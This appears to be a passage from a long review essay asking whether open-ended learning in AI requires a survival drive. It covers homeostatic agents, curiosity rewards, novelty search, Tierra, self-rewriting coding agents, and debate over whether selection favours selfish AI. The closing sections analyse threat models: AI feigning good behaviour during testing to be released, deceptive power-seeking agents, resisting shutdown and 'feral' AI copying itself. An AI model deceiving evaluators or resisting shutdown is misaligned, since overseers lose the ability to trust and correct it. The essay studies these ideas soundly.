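The answer based on expectations solves the original problem, but only if the room fails to meet the creature's needs. In a warm room with a tap and a full larder, an agent that needs warmth, water and food would find the larder, learn to open it and settle down. Without other motives, it would have little reason to learn anything else.

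Guttenberg and colleagues explain the underlying difference using a distinction from Oudeyer and Kaplan's *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (2007). A *homeostatic* motive has a resting point, a state the agent can stay in because no change would satisfy the motive better. A *heterostatic* motive has no stable resting point. Curiosity can be heterostatic if an agent tries both to predict what will happen and to find situations where its predictions fail. Each successful prediction makes the situation less rewarding, so the agent moves on.

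*Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* proposes combining a homeostatic motive with a motive to explore. The agent's knowledge of its comfort zone, the situations it can already predict, helps direct it towards situations it can't yet predict. Exploring these then expands the comfort zone. The homeostatic motive concerns predictability rather than food or safety, so the agent can explore indefinitely without being in danger.

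As an agent with a survival drive becomes safer, it has less to gain from learning more, even though it can never be completely safe. Suppose it plans 100 steps ahead. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each step, it has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Raising its chance at each step to 99.9% brings its overall chance to about 90%, a gain of more than 50 percentage points. A further improvement to 99.99% brings its overall chance to about 99%, a gain of only about 9 points.

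For an agent that planned 10,000 steps ahead, the last improvement would still raise the chance of surviving all those steps from almost zero to 37%. A survival drive could therefore sustain learning for a very long time in an agent that gave enough weight to the distant future. Homeostatic agents generally give it little weight, because the theory behind them requires discounting future rewards. At a discount of 10% per step, a reward 50 steps away keeps only about half a percent of its value.

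### How the world can keep a need alive

In the original theory, the agent's internal state stays the same unless it acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent can reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. They gave their agent a body whose state continuously moves away from the set point, even when the agent does nothing, so it always has to act again. The agent must also rest when it becomes too tired. It begins without knowing how its body or its surroundings work, and learns both from experience.

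However, an agent can keep acting forever without learning anything new. If it uses 2 units of energy per step and knows where to find a 20-unit meal, it has to eat once every ten steps. Once it has learned the route and can predict the value of each meal correctly, its prediction errors fall to zero and the learning based on them stops. Many animals have a similar routine. Laurencon and colleagues' change keeps the agent acting, but in a stable world the agent may still stop learning.

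If the food sometimes moves, the old route stops working, the errors return and the agent has to learn again. Man and colleagues' label swaps had a similar effect on their network. For learning to be open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define it, the changes must also produce new problems that the agent can solve partly by using what it learned from earlier ones. Food that moves at random among the same ten places soon offers nothing new, and food that follows an arbitrary new rule each time is no more learnable than the changing noise on Hughes and colleagues' television.

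Competition can produce such problems. Guttenberg and colleagues give the example of plants competing for sunlight. The height a plant needs depends on how tall its neighbours are, so no height is permanently enough. Similarly, if agents compete for food and all of them keep learning, a method that once fed an agent well may stop working. A satiable need then never stays satisfied, because the other agents keep making it harder to meet.

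Competition among agents that need to survive is probably the best answer to the objection that a survival need will eventually stop producing new learning. But this answer relies on the competition at least as much as on the need, since agents that compete in a game can also drive one another to find new strategies when only points are at stake. Guttenberg and colleagues add that complexity will stop growing if its disadvantages eventually outweigh its advantages, and that a fixed game probably has only so much useful complexity to discover. They give the example of an agent that learns the video game StarCraft, which cannot decide to take up knitting.

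An agent with a satiable need might also try to escape competition and change. If it can store food or build a wall to keep out its rivals, it will have fewer shortages and thus a higher total reward. Working out how to build the wall could require a lot of learning, but after that the agent would be comfortable and have little need to learn more. Hunger gives it no reason to welcome new problems and some reason to get rid of them, whereas a curious agent that did so would lose its source of reward.

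Needs can also last because the set point moves. Yoshida and colleagues cite Juechems and Summerfield's suggestion that people judge money by comparing what they have with financial goals they set themselves. Someone who saves £10,000, immediately aims for £20,000, and keeps raising her goal in this way will never reach a resting point. The same formula for drive applies to her, but she keeps saving because she keeps raising the goal, and she may never be in any danger.

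### Could curiosity grow out of hunger?

The arguments so far treat hunger and curiosity as separate motives. Yoshida and colleagues consider them complementary and suggest adding intrinsic motivation to homeostatic agents to help them explore. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) make the more ambitious suggestion that an agent rewarded only for keeping its body stable could develop curiosity.

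Horibe and Yoshida object that researchers usually build curiosity into artificial agents, for instance by writing a rule that novelty is good, so the agents' goals still come partly from the researchers. They argue that the most basic goal of living things is to avoid death, and that other goals develop to serve it. They propose a "mortal agent" that begins with homeostasis and acquires its own intrinsic motivation.

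The proposal combines homeostatic reinforcement learning with *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. The agent would have a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one moment to the next. In earlier experiments by Wang and others, recurrent networks received their latest action and reward with each new observation. After training, they behaved as if they had a model of the task, although the researchers had not given them one. Horibe and Yoshida note that a homeostatic agent already receives similar information because it senses the world, its own movements and its internal state. They therefore expect the agent to develop an implicit *world model*, a representation of how its surroundings work, and to use that model to learn and explore.

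Horibe and Yoshida report no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis, though it is at least partly plausible. If agents go through many simulated lives, each in a world where food and water are in new places, those that look around while still full will know where to go when they become hungry. Training on homeostatic reward alone could therefore favour exploration before any need is pressing. Rats that explored while well fed later benefited in much the same way.

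This exploration might stop once the agent knows enough to stay fed, because exploration that serves a need should become less valuable as the need becomes easier to meet. Horibe and Yoshida would have to show that the agent develops a general tendency to explore that persists when exploration no longer helps it survive. Harlow's monkeys suggest that evolution may have produced such a tendency in animals, but that does not show that a homeostatic reward would produce it within a practical amount of training.

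Their complaint about built-in motives also applies to the mortal agent, since an engineer would still choose its set points. Such an agent would be an improvement only if it developed many goals that the engineer had not specified.

Researchers could test whether curiosity can grow out of homeostasis and become independent of it. They could train a mortal agent in many different worlds, then move it to one with plenty of food and water and a mechanical puzzle unrelated to its needs. If the agent worked on the puzzle, and went on to other puzzles after solving it, its curiosity would have become independent. If it stayed beside the food, its earlier exploration had probably been only a way of avoiding hunger. An agent trained in the same worlds with a simple reward for finding food would be a useful comparison, because it might be just as curious.

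## Agents that explore out of curiosity

An agent driven only by hunger has little reason to learn anything else once it has found plenty of food. A curious agent might take apart the lock on the food store to see how it works. Engineers make agents curious by rewarding them for what they find out. This reward doesn't depend on food or safety, so researchers can use curious agents to study how much a system learns when its survival is not at stake.

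### Two ways to reward discovery

Artificial curiosity usually begins with a predictor, a program that predicts what the agent will observe next. Suppose a robot pushes a ball, and the predictor's output is that the ball will roll left, but it rolls right. The difference between the predicted and observed motion is the prediction error.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes two generations of his own systems. In 1990 he made the reward proportional to the prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a large error means there is something to learn. In 1991 he began to reward improvement in the predictor instead. If *e*₁ is the error on an earlier visit to a situation and *e*₂ is the error on the latest visit, the two rewards for the latest visit are:

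prediction-error reward = *e*₂

learning-progress reward = *e*₁ − *e*₂

Schmidhuber later restated learning progress in terms of data compression. For example, an agent might store a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. Once it notices the pattern, it can replace them with a short instruction to write "01" five hundred times, and its reward is the amount of storage this saves. Schmidhuber regards Newton's law of gravity as the same kind of discovery, since one formula replaces many separate records of falling objects. The saving comes only once, so a fully learned pattern brings no further reward.

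### A screen full of noise

Suppose a robot can watch two screens. One shows random digits, so the robot guesses the next digit wrong nine times out of ten, however long it watches. The other repeats a fixed sequence, which the robot gradually learns.

| Visit | Error on random digits | Error on repeated sequence | Progress on random digits | Progress on repeated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | | |
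| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If the reward is prediction error, the robot gets a reward of 0.9 each time it visits the random digits, and less and less from the repeated sequence. It will end up watching the random digits indefinitely, a trap researchers call the *noisy-TV problem*. If the reward is learning progress, the robot gets nothing from the random digits. It gets a reward from the sequence until it has learned it, and then does better to look elsewhere.

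A robot can have this problem without a television. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot doesn't know enough about its body or the wall to predict it. A reward for prediction error could therefore teach the robot to keep crashing into the wall.

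Rewarding an agent for learning progress also gives it a reason to leave the dark room. Schmidhuber considers both darkness and white noise boring because neither lets an agent's predictions improve.

Progress is harder to measure than the table suggests. Suppose the robot is wrong 80% of the time about what its gripper will do and 10% of the time about what it will see when it turns its head. If it compares its latest errors with the ones just before, switching from gripping to head-turning looks like a large improvement, even though the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan instead compared errors in similar situations, even when these were far apart in time. Oudeyer and colleagues tried this with a physical robot on a baby's play mat. Without anyone arranging a curriculum for it, the robot began with things that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those it couldn't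 learn.

What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a learner that searches only for statistical patterns, yet a short program can compute them. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions might leave the digits after a few minutes without progress and never discover the program. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) makes the related point that a useful measure of interest has to predict future progress, not just record past progress. Nobody can predict progress reliably for every problem, and an agent that follows its recent progress will give up on some problems where it would have improved if it had continued.

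### Games without a score

Most early work added curiosity to an ordinary task reward, which made it hard to tell what curiosity could achieve alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed the task reward and trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

The reward was the squared error in the agent's prediction of what it would see next. Predicting every pixel worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error, so the agents predicted a summary of the screen instead. Some summaries came from a network with fixed random connections, and others from a network trained to identify the action the agent had just taken. The trained network tended to keep the parts of the screen that the agent could control.

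Agents scored better than random play in 70% of the Atari games when they used the random summary and in 75% when they used the action-based summary. Random play is a low standard, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant with eight joints began to move in a way that resembled walking.

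Curious agents controlled both paddles in the tennis game Pong, with no score to pursue. They learned to return the ball well, but not to win points. Their rallies grew longer until they exceeded what the game software could handle, and the screen began to change colour at random.

Curious agents did worse than random play in games such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues explain that curiosity raises the score only when the novel parts of a game also earn points. Designers often build games this way because they want players to see new things as they improve. The good results therefore depend partly on game design, and a curious agent in a less carefully designed world might explore for a long time without learning anything useful.

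Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained with only this reward did not find it in any trial, so they had nothing to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the goal every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. As expected, this slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

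### Avoiding death because the beginning is familiar

Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that a game has ended, which they say can reveal much of the solution. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a program that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will achieve a high score without any curiosity. If it loses a point for every moment instead, it will try to die as soon as possible.

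Without the signal, the agents experience death only as a return to the start of the game. They still learned to avoid it. According to Burda and colleagues, the agents had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so dying earned them little curiosity reward. In Breakout, staying alive leads to increasingly complicated patterns of missing bricks, whereas losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall.

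If this explanation is right, curiosity produced survival behaviour in agents with no survival drive, the reverse of the order that the survival argument expects. However, Burda and colleagues only report the behaviour as an observation and did not test the explanation separately. One could test it by making the game restart in an unfamiliar level after each death. Curious agents should then become much less careful, and might even learn to die on purpose.

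The behaviour is also weaker than full self-preservation. Death in Breakout doesn't destroy the learning program, which keeps everything it has learned and plays again. The agent avoids a dull, familiar part of the game.

### Learning progress in a noisy world

Rewarding an agent for learning progress should protect it from distraction by noise, but measurements of progress are also noisy. An agent watching random digits may guess unusually well for a while by luck and receive a reward for improvement that did not occur.

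In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reduce the effect of luck with a second network, which predicts how large an error the agent's model would have made in a given situation before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the error the updated model actually makes. Both errors are on a logarithmic scale, so halving a small error earns the same reward as halving a large one. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

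In a simple test, one picture always led to the same next picture, and another led to a random handwritten digit. Hou and colleagues' reward fell to about zero for both after roughly 150 steps. A second method, designed to filter out noise, took about 400 steps to do the same and rewarded the random digits more for part of that time. A third method, which rewards an agent for reaching situations unlike those it remembers, kept rewarding the random digits more.

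The advantage was less clear without noise. In Mountain Car, where an agent drives a small car in a valley, the researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many the agent visited. In the ordinary version, the agent visited 76.5% of the regions with learning progress and 90.9% with one of the reward methods that Burda and colleagues had used. When the researchers added an action that produced random observations, coverage fell to 67.0% for learning progress and to 12.8% for the older method. A third method, which rewards disagreement among several predictors, fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. With noise, its results were too close to those of learning progress for five runs to firmly establish which is better.

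Hou and colleagues also tested their method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player can go a long time without scoring. The curiosity reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a new part of the game and the reward rose sharply. A curiosity reward can therefore keep an agent learning only while it can still reach something new.

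*Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) contrasts curiosity with hunger, which goes away after a meal and later returns. Curiosity about a particular fact tends to go away for good once the agent has learned it, unless the agent forgets it. A curious agent therefore has to keep finding something new, and if it can't, it stops learning.

### Goals that a learner sets itself

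An agent built to improve its predictions might spend its time watching, but to acquire skills it has to try to achieve goals. Some robots therefore choose among possible goals and practise the skill whose success rate is improving fastest.

Suppose a robot can practise reaching for a block, grasping it or stacking it on another. Over its last two practice sessions, its success rate rose from 95% to 96% at reaching and from 30% to 50% at grasping. It has never managed to stack anything. If it chooses the skill that is improving fastest, it practises grasping. Once it can grasp reliably, more practice will help little, but it will have a better chance of stacking blocks. The robot still has to try stacking now and then, because it can't measure improvement in a skill it never attempts.

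Baldassarre describes a competition that tested whether such practice was useful. In the first phase, a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper could play with some objects, but nobody gave it goals or rewards. In the second phase, the organisers asked it to recreate particular arrangements of the objects. The robot had to decide what to practise before it knew the tasks. The setup comes close to open-ended learning, although the organisers had chosen the objects and the robot's body, and the practice phase eventually ended.

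Csaky proposes extending learning-progress rewards to agents that handle observations, actions and deliberation as tokens, the small units in which language models process text. The reward is the improvement in the agent's predictions, minus penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering.

One of Csaky's hypotheses is directly relevant to the survival argument. He suggests that if an agent can't stop interacting with its surroundings, and its actions, memory and learning use up limited resources, it may be forced to improve its predictions even without a curiosity reward, because better predictions would save it wasted effort. The hypothesis would fail if tighter limits merely made the agent do less, which is a real possibility because doing nothing often uses the fewest resources. Csaky's paper is a research plan and doesn't report an experiment that would settle the question.

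### Exploring without a curiosity drive

An agent can also explore without valuing discovery for its own sake, if it expects the information to be useful. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI would have to notice and investigate surprises to achieve difficult goals, whether or not it was curious.

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer Gwern Branwen treats curiosity as a solution to problems that particular animals have. He argues that curiosity helps an animal only if the world contains useful things it doesn't already know, and if it can remember them and lives long enough to benefit. This could explain why young animals are more curious than old ones. A system trained to get as much reward as possible will learn to explore only when exploring increases its reward.

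Machines can also avoid some of the limits that make curiosity useful to animals. A kitten has to learn to pounce through play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain. The maker of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body. A fleet of robots could explore even if none of them were curious. If each robot kept acting on a different theory of the world, most might fail, but their shared network could learn from all of them. The network could also learn from recordings of people, who have already done a great deal of exploring.

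### Ten tries at an unknown option

A small example shows how exploration can follow from an ordinary task. An agent has ten tries to get the highest total reward. A known option always gives 0.5. There is a 40% chance that an unknown option always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0.

An agent that always takes the known option gets 10 × 0.5, or 5. Another agent tests the unknown option once and then keeps whichever option is better. If the unknown option is good, this agent gets 1 on all ten tries, for a total of 10. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing on the first try and 0.5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 4.5. On average it gets:

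0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7

Testing is therefore worth 1.7 more than playing safe, although the agent gets no reward for learning. The advantage comes from the later tries, when the agent can use what it learned. With two tries, testing yields 1.1 on average, compared with 1 for playing safe. With only one try left, testing yields 0.4 on average and the known option yields 0.5, so the agent should take the known option. Even with ten tries, testing wouldn't be worthwhile if the unknown option had less than about a 9% chance of being good.

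A curiosity reward changes what the agent does on the last try. If finding out about the unknown option is worth an extra 0.2, testing it has a value of 0.6, and the agent tests it even though it will never use the answer. Researchers could use this difference to distinguish curiosity from exploration that only serves the task, because only a curious agent should keep exploring when it no longer has time to benefit.

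Unlike an untrained agent, the agent in the example already knows the odds and can calculate what a test is worth. In Burda and colleagues' maze, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never reached it, so they had no chance to learn how useful exploration would have been.

Schmidhuber makes a similar argument for building in curiosity. He accepts that a sufficiently general learner would discover the value of curiosity, but argues that the search could take an enormous amount of computation, especially when task rewards are rare. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, adds that curiosity helps when rewards are deceptive, meaning that small gains lead away from a solution. An agent that ignores those gains for a while may find the solution sooner.

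This is a good reason to give many agents a curiosity reward, but it doesn't show that they need one. A recording of someone walking through the maze might have helped the agents just as much. Soares and Branwen are probably right that a capable mind can explore without valuing knowledge for itself, and Schmidhuber is probably right that curiosity is often an easier way to make a machine that capable.

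### When there is no task

The agent with ten tries explores because the options give rewards of 0.5 and 1. Without these rewards, it couldn't calculate whether testing an option is worthwhile, or which of a thousand untested options to try first. Soares and Branwen show that exploration doesn't require a curiosity drive, but the agents they describe still have a goal or a reward to maximise. A learner with no fixed task needs some other rule for choosing what to learn.

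A vague task may be enough for open-ended learning. A robot that expects to get unknown jobs next month has a reason to practise many skills now. It must still guess which jobs are likely, and it will practise different skills if it expects kitchen work than if it expects to repair bicycles.

Survival could serve as a broad task of this kind. An agent that wants to stay alive for a long time in an uncertain world has many chances to use what it learns, so it should find a lot of information worth having. This is probably the most useful thing a survival drive could contribute to learning. But survival alone would give the agent no reason to value knowledge that will never affect its safety, which may include most of mathematics and music.

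Learning progress has no such restriction. If a learner without a fixed task needs a motive, this one seems to be enough to get it started, without a survival drive. But learning progress doesn't measure whether the knowledge matters. An agent motivated only by learning progress would have no reason to study diseases rather than wallpaper patterns if both improved its predictions equally fast.

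## Evolving populations of programs

A population can learn even if none of its members is curious. Some variants leave more copies than others, and over many generations the population gains abilities that no individual set out to acquire. People often infer from this selection pressure on a population that an individual machine must have a drive to put its own survival first. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who warned that if people program advanced AI wrongly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else".

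### Ten per cent more copies

Suppose two kinds of program, A and B, share a computer's memory and do nothing but copy themselves. They start in equal numbers, but A has a more efficient copying loop and leaves 10% more copies per generation. After *n* generations, the ratio of A to B is:

1.1^*n*

After ten generations there are 2.6 copies of A for every copy of B, and after fifty there are about 117. In a memory that holds a thousand programs, only about eight would still be copies of B.

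Neither program represents its own existence or has an internal state that changes as the number of its copies rises or falls, so we have no grounds for saying that A cared more about surviving. Suppose an engineer alters the computer so that it erases any program that makes a copy, along with the copy. A program with a survival drive would have a reason to stop copying, if it could detect the danger. A would keep copying and would die out sooner than B.

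The 10% advantage could also come from something other than speed. A might take processor time from B, or a person might prefer A. What a population learns depends on where such advantages come from, and researchers have tried very different sources.

### Programs that compete for memory

The ecologist Thomas Ray built something close to this example in the early 1990s. His system, Tierra, began with a single 80-instruction program that copied itself into free memory. Copying errors and random changes produced variants. The programs took turns using the processor. When the memory was nearly full, a routine that Ray called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made errors. Ray did not score the programs. Any kind that copied itself fast enough stayed in the population.

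Shorter programs spread because they took less time to copy. Then 45-instruction programs appeared that had lost the copying routine and used their neighbours' instead, and Ray called these parasites. Some hosts became resistant, and later programs took over the processor time of parasites that used their copying routine. Ray had designed none of this. But after a while new kinds of program stopped appearing, as happened in other early artificial-life systems. Ray later ran a version across a network of computers, hoping a more varied environment would keep evolution going.

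Without deletion, Tierra's memory would have filled up and copying would have stopped. But no instruction let a program find out how close it was to deletion, so no program could try to avoid it. Even the parasites ran a fixed list of instructions that happened to work near a host. Competition for resources can therefore produce exploitation even when no individual wants to exploit others or to survive.

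### Robots selected for being different

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, selecting for novel behaviour. The usual method, search by objective, favours robots that finish closest to the exit. This fails in a maze with dead ends near the exit, because a robot may have to move away from the exit to reach it.

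Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit. It compares the place where a robot stops with the stopping places of other robots, both current ones and a stored selection of earlier ones. The robot's score is the average distance *d* to the *k* nearest of these:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

With *k* = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours scores 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from its neighbours, scores 0.2, even if the exit is just behind the wall. Robots with higher scores leave more offspring.

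In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, and search by objective found it in 3. Both methods always succeeded in the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and search by objective about 56,000. Once many robots had stopped in the easily reached places, a robot could count as novel only by stopping somewhere harder to reach.

A closed maze has a limited number of places to stop, so this kind of novelty runs out. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could score well by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. Lehman and Stanley had also chosen to count only where a robot stopped, so a robot that found a new way of moving to a place already reached earned nothing.

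The population explored, but the individual robots were not curious. Burda and colleagues' agents received a reward for surprise while they played, and they changed as a result. In novelty search, a separate program compares a robot's behavior with that of others after its run is over, and the robot has no access to that program. If the same network ran the same maze again, it would take much the same route.

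### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Tierra's parasites were ingenious but useless outside Tierra. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to evolve a skill that people need, writing software. Schmidhuber, whose curious agents are rewarded for learning progress, had earlier proposed a *Gödel machine* that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for complicated systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

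They began with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a program that gave the model instructions and tools. The model stayed the same throughout, and only the program around it evolved. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring had the best chance, but every agent had some chance.
2. The parent examined records of its own attempts at a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), proposed a new feature, and wrote it into a copy of its own code.
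3. The new agent attempted some of the benchmark's problems.
4. If the new agent ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discarded it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. These improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19% of a larger SWE-bench sample, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

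Two simpler versions did less well. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not lead to better modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, each working agent replaced the previous one, so a bad change held back everything that came later. The archive avoided this problem by keeping weak agents too. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. Innovation here depended on keeping old programs, whereas Tierra had to delete them to make room for new ones.

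The full version was still improving when the run ended after about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run. The agents could not change the language model, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, all of which Zhang and colleagues had fixed.

An agent could leave descendants only if it could still edit code, a condition that resembles the minimal criterion in Soros and Stanley's proposal for open-ended evolution. But the system applied this condition from outside, and Zhang and colleagues describe nothing in the agents that monitored or protected their ability to reproduce. The agents looked for their own weaknesses because the procedure required it.

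### Successors with changing tests

A fixed benchmark limits how long this kind of learning can last. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents learn by comparing their failures on different problems, or by comparing an attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. Their success rate on 60 Polyglot problems rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, which leaves little to gain on those problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that chooses parents by how well their descendants do, reached 77.9% with the same number of tests. Improvement on one benchmark may also fail to carry over to another. On a harder benchmark, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 13.3% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 16.7% that its unevolved ancestor solved, while the best agent from the Mendel Gödel Machine solved 26.7%.

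In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed a different limit by letting agents rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve. The agents added records of past scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. The researchers then applied the evolved procedures to a field new to them, grading olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the typical score had risen from 0 to 0.63 with the evolved procedures but stayed at 0 with the original one. Part of the rise came from learning to give answers in the required format. People still chose the tasks and the scoring, and the researchers say they have not shown that improvement can continue without limit.

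*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest of the successors towards continuing innovation, and it changes the scoring as well. Its name comes from the hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors are also evolving. The system evolves coding agents alongside agents that review their code. For a period, one reviewer stays the same and grades every coder's work, in addition to the benchmark's own tests. Meanwhile, new reviewers evolve and judge examples whose correct verdicts are already known. If one of them does better than the current reviewer, it takes over, and the system erases the old reviewer's grades. Later reviewers also earn credit for rejecting coders' work that the old one had accepted.

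On DeepSWE, another software benchmark, the best coder from this system solved 82.1% of problems that the search had not used, compared with 75% for the best coder from a search with fixed evaluation. The two searches at first did about equally well for the same cost, but the one with fixed evaluation then found no better coder in the rest of its run, while the other kept improving. This comparison alone does not separate the benefit of having a reviewer from the benefit of changing it.

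Iacob and colleagues also ran a simpler comparison in which agents designed rewards for training a four-legged robot in simulation. The robot always walked over the same ground in one condition and met progressively larger obstacles in the other. The agents then designed rewards for jumping. All five searches with changing obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without them. A changing test can therefore keep a search productive for longer. But the experiments did not require a coder or a reviewer to care whether it kept its place, and people still supplied the examples used to judge the reviewers.

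*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves agents without using benchmark scores. A language model wrote several modified versions of the same agent, inspected their code, and combined the compatible changes. Automatic checks alone determined whether the result could run and be used as an agent. Success on a sample of 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro rose from 60% to 85.6%, almost as high as with the Darwin Gödel Machine (86.7%) or the Huxley-Gödel Machine (88.3%). When Ren and colleagues removed the checks that filter out broken versions, performance collapsed. The lineage therefore needed a test of viability, but an outside program could supply it, and the ideas for improvement came from the language model's judgement.

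### Wild evolution or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution is already shaping AI outside such experiments. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on some of their differences, and some differences lead to more descendants. He argues that AI meets these conditions because systems differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some survive in the market while others don't. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI. He predicts that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and seek power.

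Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made most dogs friendly by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but that AI systems are domesticated because people control which ones get built, copied and released. In the earlier example, A's advantage might come from allowing people to switch it off. If companies therefore made 10% more copies of it each generation, A would outnumber a program that resisted shutdown by 117 to 1 after fifty generations.

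Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could select AI systems for being lethal. It also doesn't always remove old instincts. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) notes that farm animals still struggle when in distress, after thousands of years of breeding. But their wild ancestors had already acquired an instinct for self-preservation through blind selection, so breeders didn't create the instinct but failed to remove it.

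Competition could still produce AI that nobody wants, even if people make every decision. Boudry and Friederich answer that competitive industries can become safer, as aviation did when passengers demanded safety and regulators enforced it. This comparison is less reassuring for AI, because buyers may not notice what a system tends to do when nobody is checking, whereas everyone notices a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that modern AI is opaque, and reply that early breeders selected successfully without knowing about genes. That is true, but breeders can't select against a trait they can't detect. Selfishness might therefore persist unnoticed, although this gives no reason to expect it to grow.

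An AI system that already wanted to survive might also behave well during testing to get released. Boudry and Friederich object that this argument assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. Their objection works against the claim that selection would create a survival drive, but it doesn't apply to instrumental self-preservation, which they set aside.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses the word for traits that expand AI's influence at the expense of humans, such as helping people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI systems. A system with such traits doesn't need a wish to survive, and neither did Tierra's parasites. Boudry and Friederich, by contrast, call an advanced AI selfish if its own continued existence is one of its unconditional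 goals. Hendrycks could therefore be right that competition will reduce human control over AI, even if it doesn't give AI systems survival drives.

Both sides expect trouble if AI "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human supervision and competes for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree that many generations of such competition could produce systems that resist shutdown. The self-improving coding agents have not reached that stage, because they write their own variants but people set the rules for which ones reproduce. Even blind selection can favour a survival drive only among individuals complex enough to have one, and Tierra's programs were too simple.

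### Is self-perpetuation the only goal?

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Freestone argues more broadly that self-perpetuation is the final goal, and perhaps the only one, because other goals appear only where they help something to persist. He thinks the usual account of instrumental self-preservation, in which an AI that manages someone's schedule would protect itself for the sake of the schedule, has the order backwards. Since anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, he concludes that a competent AI would have to put self-perpetuation first.

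Freestone admits that the principle is tautological, and he doubts that even living things have goals in the full sense. If we apply the principle to the two programs, we can conclude that A perpetuated itself better than B. But this only restates that there are now 117 times as many copies of A, and it doesn't give either program a goal.

The version of A that lets people switch it off is a harder case for Freestone. Each copy shuts down when asked, and this is why the kind spreads. Freestone could reply that the kind perpetuates itself, but this reply no longer supports the prediction that a competent AI would protect itself, because a kind can spread without giving any of its members a reason to resist shutdown.

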